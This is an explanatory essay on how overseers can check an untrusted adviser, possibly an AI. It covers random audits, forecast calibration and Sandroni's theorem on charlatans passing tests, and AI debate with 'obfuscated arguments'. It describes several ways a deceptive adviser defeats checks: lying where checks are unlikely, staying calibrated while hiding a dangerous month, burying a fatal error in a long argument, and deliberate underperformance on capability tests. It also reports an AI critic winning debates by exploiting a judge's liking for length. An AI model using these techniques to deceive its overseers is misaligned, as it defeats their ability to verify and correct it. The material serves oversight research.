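A buyer who could see all four features would gain 0.60. The seller's hint therefore makes a sale noticeably more likely but benefits the buyer little or not at all. If the seller named only the best feature, a buyer who followed the hint would average 0.40, so at this price the buyer would ignore it.

Ball and Gao also proved a limit on how well any such arrangement can separate good products from nearly good ones. A product with three good features must sell at least three-quarters as often as a product with four. The seller of the weaker product can copy the other seller's message, and the buyer will notice only if the check falls on the bad feature. By the same bound, a dam with 19 sound parts out of 20 would win approval at least 95% as often as a dam with no faults, even if the one bad part were the foundation.

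### Who should choose what to check?

Ball and Gao's model builds on Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), in which a listener can check one of two facts before accepting or rejecting a speaker's request. Glazer and Rubinstein later showed that the listener can in theory do just as well if the speaker chooses which fact to reveal.

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reports an experiment on this question with 540 students. A sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, or at least 9 in another version. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Some receivers saw neither card, some chose one to look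 at, and some saw whichever card the sender chose. The table shows how often receivers decided correctly.

| Total needed for a good hand | No card shown | Receiver chose the card | Sender chose the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| 9 | 64% | 87% | 83% |

Seeing one card helped receivers a lot, and who chose the card made no statistically significant difference. Without a card, receivers did no better than if they had ignored the messages and given the same answer every time.

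The check did not make senders much more honest. In the version with a threshold of 11, they admitted to 12% of bad hands when receivers saw no card, 19% when receivers chose the card and 20% when senders chose it, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Receivers decided better mainly because they had seen a card and sometimes caught a lie. When receivers chose the card and the sender had claimed a good hand, receivers found a false number in 30% of checks.

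Senders also tended to lie about the card that was less likely to be checked. When they had a bad hand that included a 7, 8 or 9, they usually told the truth about the high card and exaggerated the low one. They did this 79% of the time when they chose which card to show and 61% of the time when the receiver chose.

Receivers could have used their check better. They looked at the card with the higher claimed value only 65% of the time. Burdea and colleagues calculated that receivers would have been right about 85% of the time, instead of 78%, if they had always looked at that card and followed a stricter rule for accepting. Under that rule, they would have accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and the card matched the claim and was at least a 7.

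The experiment doesn't suggest that the water authority should let its adviser choose what to check. There, the receiver could see either card, and both counted equally towards the total. An adviser hiding an eroding foundation would show the authority the dam's gauges but never the ground beneath it. Burdea and colleagues warn that receivers may lose more by giving up control in more complicated settings.

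### What the overseer must be able to do

Carroll and Egorov's mechanism works only if the adviser cannot predict the check when it makes its report. If the candidate knew that the firm would always test maths because the coding test was expensive, he could report a share of 0.3. The firm would find 0.6, divide by 0.3 and conclude that he had the maximum total of 2. The authority should therefore pick its borehole site at random after the adviser has reported, and include sites that are awkward to reach.

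The overseer also has to carry out the check. This is easy in the hiring example, because the candidate reports only a share and the firm still needs a test score to learn his total. It is harder when the adviser reports everything. An authority that expects honest reports has little reason to pay for a check that should only confirm them, but an adviser who foresees this has no reason to be honest. The authority could commit to the check by paying a driller in advance.

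To check each claim with the right probability, the authority must know what each claim is worth to the adviser. Suppose two claims are worth 8 and 2, but the authority thinks they are worth 5 each and checks them equally often. An adviser whose larger claim is false earns 2 by admitting it and an average of 5 by lying. The authority doesn't need to know how common sound dams are, but it does need to know the adviser's motives, and it may know even less about those when the adviser is an AI.

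The firm must also read each check correctly. Suppose the candidate honestly reports a share of 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for coding, but the coding test gives 0.25 instead of 0.20. The firm divides the result by coding's share and puts his total at 1.0 instead of 0.8, so an error of 0.05 in the test becomes an error of 0.2 in the total. Dividing by a smaller share magnifies the error more. In an earlier working paper, Carroll and Egorov (2017) found that any noise in the test rules out full learning, although in their example the firm gets closer to the truth as the noise shrinks. Errors are more serious when the overseer punishes every mismatch as a lie, because one bad reading can then ruin an honest adviser.

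Tests of an AI model's abilities can also mislead because the model may do badly on purpose. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. In one of their applications, an overseer tests a model and then decides which actions to permit, without knowing how far the model's aims differ from the overseer's. If more capable models have aims closer to the overseer's, the overseer can do as well as if it had known the model's abilities and aims from the start. If more capable models have aims further from the overseer's, testing doesn't help, and the overseer can do no better than give every model the same permissions.

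## Can a good track record show that an adviser is truthful?

Someone who knows nothing about the future can often produce a good forecasting record on purpose. This is the main finding of statisticians and economists who have studied what such a record can prove. It matters to the water authority, which will be tempted to trust an adviser whose record is good. After ten years the authority will have 120 monthly forecasts to compare with what happened, and unlike drilling a hole, this test is free.

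### Calibration

A single forecast of a 25% chance of rain is hard to call right or wrong, because it is compatible with both rain and dry weather. The usual solution is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 25% of the days when he says 25%, on about 70% of the days when he says 70%, and so on.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, compare three forecasters in a place where dry and rainy days alternate:

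| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Calibrated if this continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain | |
| Forecaster A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Forecaster B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | No |

Forecaster C is poorly calibrated because it never rains on days when C forecasts a 10% chance and always rains on days when C forecasts a 90% chance. But C's forecasts are still more useful than A's for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

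We can measure how far a forecaster is from calibration by averaging the squared gap between each forecast p and how often it rained on days when he forecast p. Each forecast is weighted by the share of days on which he used it. A and B score 0, and C scores 0.01. A forecaster counts as calibrated if the score falls towards zero as the record grows.

Checking a track record does catch people who aren't trying to beat the check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that optimists making ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005 gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

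### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

In the theory of forecast testing, a charlatan is a forecaster who knows nothing about the future but tries to pass the test anyway. *Learning Algorithms From Game Theory* (Roth, 2025) describes a test that only compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. A charlatan can pass it by forecasting 100% if it rained yesterday and 0% if it didn't, because the sum of his forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than one. He would fail a calibration test, because it doesn't rain on all the days he forecasts 100%.

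No fixed forecasting rule can guarantee calibration. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance. He makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, so the score never falls below 0.25.

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a charlatan can escape this trap by choosing his forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the charlatan's method and all his past forecasts, but not today's random draw. The charlatan will then almost certainly end up calibrated, whatever the weather does. The proof has four steps:

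1. Treat forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. The forecaster wants a low calibration score and the opponent wants a high one. The forecaster may use only round values, such as whole percentages.
2. Suppose the opponent has to announce his plan first, including the odds of anything he leaves to chance. The forecaster can then calculate tomorrow's chance of rain from the plan and the weather so far, and announce the nearest round value. Over many days this gives a low score.
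3. Apply the minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players have finitely many options and may randomise, a player loses nothing by having to commit to a strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised method that does as well against every plan as he could have done by hearing the plan in advance.
4. One plan open to the opponent is simply to pick a sequence of wet and dry days. The method therefore works on every sequence.

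The third step shows that a method exists without identifying it, but a simple one works. The charlatan keeps a tally for each value he is allowed to forecast. The tally is the number of rainy days on which he used that value minus the number expected if the forecast were accurate. A positive tally means the forecast has been too low.

Suppose the tally is +3 for forecasts of 40% and −2 for forecasts of 50%. The charlatan announces 40% with probability 2/5 and 50% with probability 3/5. His total error is the sum of the squared tallies. This error rises on average by 0.53 if it rains and by 0.45 if it stays dry, so the opponent can do little to increase it. If he had announced 40% for certain, rain would have added 3.96.

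If the tally for any permitted forecast is exactly zero, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise, he can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts, because the tally for 0% must be positive and the tally for 100% must be negative, so the tallies change sign somewhere between them. Roth shows that with enough permitted values, the average miscalibration shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of days.

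Forecasts with many possible outcomes used to be much harder to fake, because the number of days the known methods needed grew exponentially with the number of outcomes. In *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, Peng (2025) found a method that needs far fewer days. At any chosen accuracy, the number it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of outcomes.

An overseer could look for patterns that plain calibration misses. Suppose the weather repeats two dry days and then two wet ones. Someone who always says 50% is calibrated, even on odd and even days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so the overseer could check those days on their own. In 2003, however, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a charlatan can eventually satisfy every check on any list, even an endless list of all the checks a computer could carry out. His record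 will look right in hindsight, but his next forecast may still be far from the true chance of rain.

### Sandroni's theorem

The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that calibration is not the only test a charlatan can pass. His result covers any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of days and that anyone who forecasts the true probabilities will pass with high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. For every such test, a charlatan has a strategy that passes with at least the same probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

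If a test may fail an informed forecaster at most 5% of the time, four days is too short for it to catch a charlatan who always says 50%. There are 16 possible sequences of wet and dry days, and his forecasts give each a probability of 6.25%. If the test failed him on even one, it would also fail an informed forecaster more than 5% of the time in a place where 50% was correct. Over five days there are 32 sequences, each with a probability of about 3.1%, so the test can fail him on one of them, such as rain on all five days. The charlatan then needs a cleverer strategy to be sure of passing.

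The minimax theorem guarantees that the charlatan has a strategy for passing the test. If an opponent had to announce how he would generate the weather, the charlatan could forecast the announced probabilities and pass 95% of the time, as any informed forecaster does. By the theorem, some randomised strategy does just as well without the announcement. Foster and Vohra trace the result to the fact that an opponent gains nothing by choosing his plan at random. A random choice among plans is itself a plan with definite probabilities, and the test has to pass someone who forecasts those probabilities.

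A pass therefore gives an overseer no evidence about whether the adviser is an expert or a capable charlatan, because both were equally likely to pass. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the theorem to tests with no time limit, as long as any rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. It also showed that if informed experts would accept a contract that penalizes them for failing such a test, a charlatan who judges the contract by his worst case would accept it too, however large the penalty.

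Scoring forecasts for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Forecaster A's average squared error is 0.25 and C's is 0.01, so C is better. But if the weather were a series of fair coin tosses, 0.25 would be the best possible score. An overseer who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can use scores to rank forecasters, but not to tell whether any of them knows the true probabilities.

### Escapes and their costs

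Every way to avoid the theorem's conclusion drops one of its assumptions. One assumption is that the charlatan knows the test, or at least the odds with which the overseer will choose among several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that no single strategy can pass all suitable tests, so a secret test might catch him. The overseer then has to keep its choice of test unpredictable to an adviser who may know the overseer well.

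The authority could also demand a complete theory before any data arrive, with a forecast for every possible history, including ones that never happen. For 360 monthly yes-or-no questions, that is more than 10^108 forecasts, so the adviser would have to supply a formula or a program. An AI adviser could in effect supply a frozen copy of itself, which the authority could question about any history.

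Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test of a complete theory can pass informed experts without letting any charlatan guarantee a pass. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test without this assumption in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009). Their test starts from a fixed list of reference sequences and rejects a theory if the outcomes fall within a narrow band around any of them. It uses the theory's own forecasts to make the bands so narrow that the theory gives them a negligible total probability, so a true theory almost never fails. A charlatan who picks a theory at random can't guarantee a pass, because some outcomes lie inside the bands of nearly every theory he might pick.

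But the guarantee is weak. The outcomes that expose a charlatan form a large set in a topological sense, but they may still be unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that their test will probably reject a charlatan, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. For any finite list of processes that might generate the data, a charlatan can arrange to pass with near certainty, whichever of them is the real one.

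The overseer can also use outside knowledge to rule out some processes that might generate the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni studied the case in which the true probability is never close to 50%. Suppose the overseer knows that each day's chance of rain is always at least 60% or at most 40%. It can require forecasts to stay within the same limits and count how often the weather falls on the predicted side. An expert will be right on at least 60% of days on average. If high-chance and low-chance days come in random order, a charlatan will be right on only about half. About 265 days are enough to tell them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

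This test is "prequential", meaning it uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. It works because the restriction invalidates the minimax argument. A lottery between a 40% day and a 60% day can produce a 50% day, which the restriction forbids. But if the authority's restriction were wrong, an honest expert who correctly said 50% would fail the test.

Many natural restrictions don't help. The theorem still holds if the true probability always lies within one range, such as 20% to 70%. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, studied outcomes whose order carries no information, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. They found a prequential test that no charlatan can be sure of passing, but it needs an endless record. Even for such outcomes, a charlatan can still pass any test that stops after a fixed number of days.

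*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives the overseer its own beliefs about how the data might arise. The test can then separate experts from charlatans with a probability that is high according to those beliefs. It wrongly rejects experts when the overseer would quickly have learned the true probabilities without them. This may be acceptable, since those experts had little to teach.

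### Several experts, and experts who can learn

An overseer with two advisers can test each against the other. In 2008 Feinberg and Stewart proposed cross-calibration, which groups days by the combination of forecasts the experts gave and checks each group separately. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, while another says 10% and 90% equally often, and both of the second forecaster's figures match how often it rains. The first forecaster looks calibrated alone, but it rained on 90% of the days when the second said 90%, so 50% was wrong for those days. An informed expert is certain to pass the test in the long run, whatever the others do. If at least one expert is informed, a charlatan has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of the processes that could be generating the outcomes.

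Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed testing two experts by comparing the probabilities their forecasts gave to what actually happened. If one of them knows the truth, the test either identifies that expert or shows that the other's forecasts were also close to the truth.

Comparing forecasters works less well when none of them is informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives the example of a fair coin deciding whether it rains, while one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and another always gives 10%. After five wet and five dry days, the record is 135 times as probable under the 60% forecasts as under the 10% forecasts. The paper's test ranks forecasters by this ratio and would put the 60% forecaster first with 99% confidence, although both are wrong. Olszewski and Sandroni found a stronger limit. If a test has to pick out an expert who knows the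 truth, candidates who all lack that knowledge can still pass with false forecasts that they produced independently.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define expertise differently. Their expert may start out knowing no more than a charlatan, but knows how to learn more. The overseer offers a contract with a fixed payment. Whoever accepts it names the outcome he thinks least likely and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

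Suppose the question is whether a clinical trial will succeed. The chance of success is 75% under one theory and 25% under the other. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. A charlatan who thinks success and failure equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time, while an expert who follows the pilot study expects to pay it 3/8 of the time. The payment is 45, the penalty is 100 and the study costs 5. The charlatan expects to lose 5, so he refuses. The expert expects to gain 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5, so he accepts.

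The contract doesn't deter every charlatan. One who believes that success has a 60% chance will accept it and name failure, expecting to gain 5. Whitmeyer and Zhang proved that no contract can both attract every expert and deter charlatans whatever they believe. Their contract also requires the overseer to know roughly how much the expert can learn and at what cost.

### Tests that take too much computing to fool

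Sandroni's theorem guarantees that the charlatan has a strategy, but not that he could carry it out in a reasonable time. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, built a fast test that an efficient charlatan could pass only by solving a hard problem. The test treats the record of outcomes as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. It fails a forecaster only if the list is correct and his forecasts, made after the number was known, gave that list a probability below some small threshold, such as 5%.

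An informed forecaster rarely fails, because outcomes that truly have less than a 5% chance occur less than 5% of the time. But suppose the record begins with 8,051, and the forecaster must then predict its prime factors, 97 and 83, which take 14 digits in binary. A charlatan has to factor 8,051 to pass, because saying 50% for every digit gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 16,384, far below 5%.

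If a charlatan's forecasting method could pass on every record, someone could use it to factor any number. They would give it the number and draw digits at random with the probabilities it gives. Each attempt would have at least a 5% chance of producing the right factors, so it would take at most 20 attempts on average, and multiplying the factors together would confirm the answer. So if factoring is hard, no efficient charlatan can always pass.

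A new method for factoring would defeat this test, but Fortnow and Vohra have a stronger one. To pass it, a charlatan would have to solve any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. They also showed that an overseer with somewhat more computing power than the charlatan can always build a test he will fail. The test computes a sequence of outcomes to which his method assigns a very low probability. If that sequence occurs, the test rejects anyone who gave it a tiny probability. An overseer with less computing power than its adviser can't use this construction.

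Sandroni's theorem seems more relevant to practical forecasting than Fortnow and Vohra concluded. The factoring test passes everyone unless the record happens to encode a large number and its factors, which gauge readings will almost never do. A charlatan can satisfy the ordinary calibration test by keeping a few running tallies.

Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, proved a seemingly opposite result. If an efficient computation generates the outcomes, an efficient charlatan can pass, with high probability, every efficient test that informed forecasters pass. The results differ because Fortnow and Vohra's main proofs put no limit on what can generate the outcomes. The record may therefore contain the factors of a number that no efficient computation could factor, and an informed forecaster knows those factors.

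One of their examples seems to remove this difference. A process could efficiently pick two large primes at random, multiply them, and reveal the product first and the primes afterwards. Any forecaster who passed the factoring test would have to factor such products. If Chung and colleagues' theorem covered this process, it would give an efficient way to factor them. Unless these products are easy to factor, the theorem can therefore apply only to processes without hidden information of this kind. It fits processes whose next probabilities anyone could compute efficiently from the public record.

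A test can therefore defeat an efficient charlatan when the outcomes reveal a fact that was fixed earlier and that nobody could efficiently work out from the information then public. The state of a dam's foundation is also hidden, but nobody has shown that working it out from gauge readings is as hard as finding primes from their product. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) sets forecasters the related but stricter goal of matching the real process on every test in a chosen set.

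### Ignorance and lying

All these theorems are about forecasters who know too little, whereas the adviser at the dam knows about the erosion and hides it. An informed liar can ignore what it knows and follow the charlatan's strategy, so it can pass any test that a charlatan with the same computing power can pass. But the strategy determines the forecasts, which may not be the ones the liar wants the overseer to believe.

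Suppose a gauge has a 30% chance each month of reaching its alarm level, and the adviser wants the authority to believe the chance is 5%. If the adviser says 5% every month, alarms will come six times as often as forecast, and it will fail the calibration test once there are enough months to count. If it switches to the charlatan's tallies, the tally for 5% will keep rising and push its forecasts up to about 30%. It will then pass the test, but only because it no longer understates the chance.

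An adviser can deceive more when the true chances vary and only it knows how. Suppose the chance of an alarm is 10% in seven months and 90% in the eighth. The adviser can say 20% in all eight and be perfectly calibrated, because 20% is the average. An authority that lowers the reservoir only when the forecast is above 50% will then leave it full in the dangerous month. To stay calibrated, the adviser has to make the seven safer months look twice as risky as they are. Calibration constrains the average of its forecasts, but the adviser can still choose which months to group under the same forecast.

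If the dangerous months always follow heavy snow, the authority could catch this lie by checking the months after heavy snow separately. Alarms will occur in 90% of them, although the adviser said 20%. Cross-calibration against an honest expert would also expose the lie, even if nobody thought to check for snow. Someone who already knew the true probabilities could reject the false forecasts directly, but wouldn't need the adviser.

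Sandroni's theorem guarantees a way to pass a given test, but it doesn't settle whether a liar could pass while making a particular set of false forecasts. The liar has to find that out. A liar that claims the dam will stand for thirty years avoids this difficulty, because the claim adds nothing to its record until the dam fails or the thirty years pass.

A good record can still be evidence of the adviser's knowledge if the authority's own staff can't come close to matching it. If the foundation later turns out to have been eroding all along, that record will make it harder to believe the adviser simply made a mistake.

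## When is an argument too long to check?

The adviser's record with the gauges doesn't help the authority judge its 5,000-step engineering case that the dam will stand for thirty years. Someone has to read the steps. At an hour a step, a staff engineer could check 50 of them, chosen at random, in a little over a week. Even if the engineer always recognises a wrong step on reading it, the value of that week depends on how many steps are wrong:

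| Wrong steps among the 5,000 | Chance that 50 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4,750 |
| 10 | 10% | About 1,290 |
| 100 | 64% | About 150 |
| 1,000 | 99.999% | 14 |

The engineer will almost certainly find an error if a fifth of the steps are wrong, but will miss it 99 times out of 100 if only one step is wrong.

How hard an argument is to check depends on both its length and how few errors are enough to support a false conclusion. Suppose the authority estimates the average strength of the soil from 5,000 samples. A liar would have to falsify hundreds of them to move the average much, so checking 50 would probably find a false one. But a chain of 5,000 deductions can reach a false conclusion through a single error. Such an argument is sensitive, meaning that errors in a few of its steps can overturn its conclusion.

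Honest arguments can be sensitive too. If each of the 5,000 steps independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%.

Random checks don't use what other experts know. If a rival engineer could point to the wrong step, the authority would only have to read that step.

### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed using AI systems as the rivals. Two of them debate the answer to a question, and a human picks the winner. In each round they narrow the dispute to one part of the argument, until they reach a claim small enough for the human to judge. A system can win by showing a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, so the human never has to read the rest. If each round halved the dam's engineering case, thirteen rounds would reduce it to a single step. Developers would reward the systems for winning, in the hope that honest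 answers are easier to defend. In an interview with Filan (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends a destination, and the other objects that the user's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that a fast passport service costs less than the flight to the rival destination, and the user can check that.

The method depends on the honest side being able to find the flaw.

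### The physics debates

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. Both knew more physics than the judge, who had ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

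Early debates, in which people could write what they liked, didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore made each debater support a position with two to four short claims, then focused the debate on one disputed claim.

Dishonest debaters next took advantage of ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air in one claim but only the ice in another. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater can ask an earlier copy of the opponent what it meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning has become more convenient. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters rewound the debate if an answer came as a surprise. Cross-examination is a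 consistency check, and it catches liars who need a word to mean two things but not liars whose claims all agree.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a problem that none of their rules had fixed. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The adviser at the dam could use this kind of argument, called an obfuscated argument.

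Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She argued the dishonest side using Bernoulli's principle (a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster), which seemed to imply higher pressure in one pipe and so a longer jet. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But debate was supposed to spare judges from comparing whole arguments, which they can't do well in a subject they don't understand.

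As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. The evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The team also didn't report how often these arguments fooled judges. The same reader wondered whether the problem was peculiar to physics. All the debaters were people, and AI systems might be better at building such arguments or at finding the flaws in them.

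### How an obfuscated argument works

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for a dishonest debater. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest expert would say. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends each of those statements by repeating the process.

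Suppose the dam's foundation is eroding, and the adviser thinks there is an even chance that a layer of clay beneath it is unbroken. The adviser makes two claims:

1. The clay is unbroken.
2. If the clay is unbroken, the foundation is sound.

Since the foundation isn't sound, exactly one of these is false. The first is false if the clay is broken, and the second is false if it isn't. Neither the adviser nor a rival engineer knows which one is false. When the adviser supports each claim with two more, only one of the resulting four is false. In a version that Barnes and Christiano worked out in formal logic, every further round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false, and each claim is equally likely to be that one. After twelve rounds there are 4,096 claims, and a critic who has to guess which branch to follow in each round has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching the false one.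 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that the critic can do no better than guess.

This also limits what an overseer could learn by questioning the adviser about each step. The adviser knows the conclusion is false, but it sincerely thinks any particular step is almost certainly true. A perfect lie detector could catch it lying about the foundation but couldn't locate the error in the argument.

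An argument can contain several errors and still be hard to attack. Barnes and colleagues imagined debaters who know the total count of something over a long range. They can count short stretches exactly but only estimate longer ones. A liar who overstates the total by eight can split the excess between the two halves of the range, then split it again in each later round. After twelve rounds there are 4,096 short stretches, and perhaps eight of the counts are wrong by one. A critic who guesses in each round then has about one chance in 512 of reaching an error.

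### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, an efficient computation that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

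1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but not which. (If X happened to fall between the two primes, both would be false. Stopping the search at the square root of RSA-2048, which only the smaller prime lies below, ensures that exactly one is.)

A critic who could always pick the false claim could factor the number. For a small number such as 8,051, the search runs from 2 to 89, and each correct pick halves the range, so seven picks are enough to find the factor 83. RSA-2048 would take about 1,024 picks. If factoring is hard, no efficient critic can pick the false claim reliably. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a formal account from 2024, the dishonest debater splits the range into many intervals and claims that none contains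 a factor. The critic then has to check every interval, so debate no longer saves the time it was supposed to.

The dishonest debater can also complain that the honest proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this to work in practice. Checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so a critic should have been able to find any mistake. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument, and got no answer in the discussion. The objection seems right, because the proof isn't very long. The RSA-2048 example shows that locating a flaw can be as hard as factoring, but support for the claim that obfuscated arguments look like honest ones has to come from the physics examples.

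### Why the judge can't tell them apart

That claim has four premises:

1. **A few errors would overturn either argument.** Both the honest argument and the obfuscated one are sensitive.
2. **Both are too long for random checks.** If there were an error, the judge would probably miss it.
3. **The critic makes the same complaint about both.** An honest critic knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the error. A dishonest critic facing a sound argument can pretend to be in that position.
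4. **The honest side can't show that a critic would have found any error.** It may not be true that a critic would have, or the honest debater may not know. The debater may also know it only from long experience, which is hard to put into an argument.

The fourth premise fails for RSA-2048. When all four hold, the judge has little evidence except random checks. Every step of the honest argument will pass, but so will 4,999 of the 5,000 steps in an obfuscated one. A judge who is 50% confident that an argument is sound should become only 50.3% confident after seeing 50 random steps pass.

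The judge still has to decide what to do when nobody can find an error. Under the team's 2019 rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so an obfuscated argument would win. If judges instead rejected every long argument that a critic doubted, honest arguments would lose too. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about a dishonest debater who could force a draw as about one who could win, because debates that kept ending in draws would be useless. A draw would suit the adviser at the dam if the authority leaves the reservoir full whenever it is unsure.

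### Possible giveaways

A judge can't identify obfuscated arguments just by their length and their dependence on many claims all being true, because Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can have both features. They wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and one already had more than 20 claims when only a single branch had reached a claim small enough to judge. To side with the honest debater on such small claims, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

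AI judges may even prefer longer arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI critic to persuade a weaker AI judge that solutions to maths problems were wrong. When the critic had no word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers.

Obfuscated arguments also differ from the way anyone would actually come to hold the belief, but so do many honest ones. An experienced engineer may reach a conclusion through shortcuts and instinct. To persuade a layperson, she has to justify the instinct or make a full argument without it. This objection is convincing because any expert who explains something to a non-expert faces the same difficulty.

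The argument's structure might look unnatural, as when someone splits all numbers at an arbitrary X to show that a number is prime, and a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. Barnes and Christiano agreed, but thought their physics arguments weren't odd in this way. When a reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated, they called it the obvious next step but worried that an expert's suspicion might rest only on a feeling, built up over many problems, that one approach is cleaner than another. If the expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge, it doesn't help. Barnes told Filan that she might notice something fishy in an argument about mechanics but would have no idea what was normal in quantum physics. This is the least settled of the three replies, because a judge with better training or a better way to question experts might do better, and nobody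 had tested that.

A reader commenting on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* hoped that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in circumstances people could learn to recognise, because the liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which in most subjects might soon lead to a contradiction. A reply said that weaker versions are probably common. For example, a debater asked for the best design can offer the best it has found so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, judges could check the answer by giving the critic more time and seeing whether the verdict changes. Extra time doesn't help much with factoring, though, because the gap between having no factor and finding one is so wide.

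### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The original theory of debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could therefore always find the flaw in an argument. Under that assumption, a judge limited to efficient computation can get the right answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Real debaters have limits, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that earlier hopes for debate had been too optimistic. If the debaters are also limited to efficient computation, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the complexity class MA.

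The letters in MA stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin can find any proof, no matter how hard the search, and he gives it to Arthur in writing. Arthur can do only efficient computation, but he may toss coins to help him check the proof. A claim belongs to MA if Merlin can convince Arthur whenever it is true, and has only a small chance of convincing him when it is false. The proof is a short certificate because Arthur has to be able to check it, but he may occasionally reach the wrong verdict.

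Debaters have Arthur's limits. They can save the human a lot of reading by checking a long argument themselves and showing the human only the disputed step. But if the argument is sensitive and too long for the debaters to check, nobody can safely rely on it.

One reader proposed that each debater write out a complete argument in advance, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported step. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work, but only if the argument was short enough to write out. In that case, developers could skip the debate and have an AI model trained to imitate a human checker read every step.

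The 5,000-step argument about the dam would probably be short enough to check. An AI model that could judge one step a minute would finish in three and a half days. But the steps may depend on an AI's own concepts, which people can't follow. If each step took another 5,000 steps to explain in terms that people could judge, there would be 25 million steps, and the same model would need more than 47 years.

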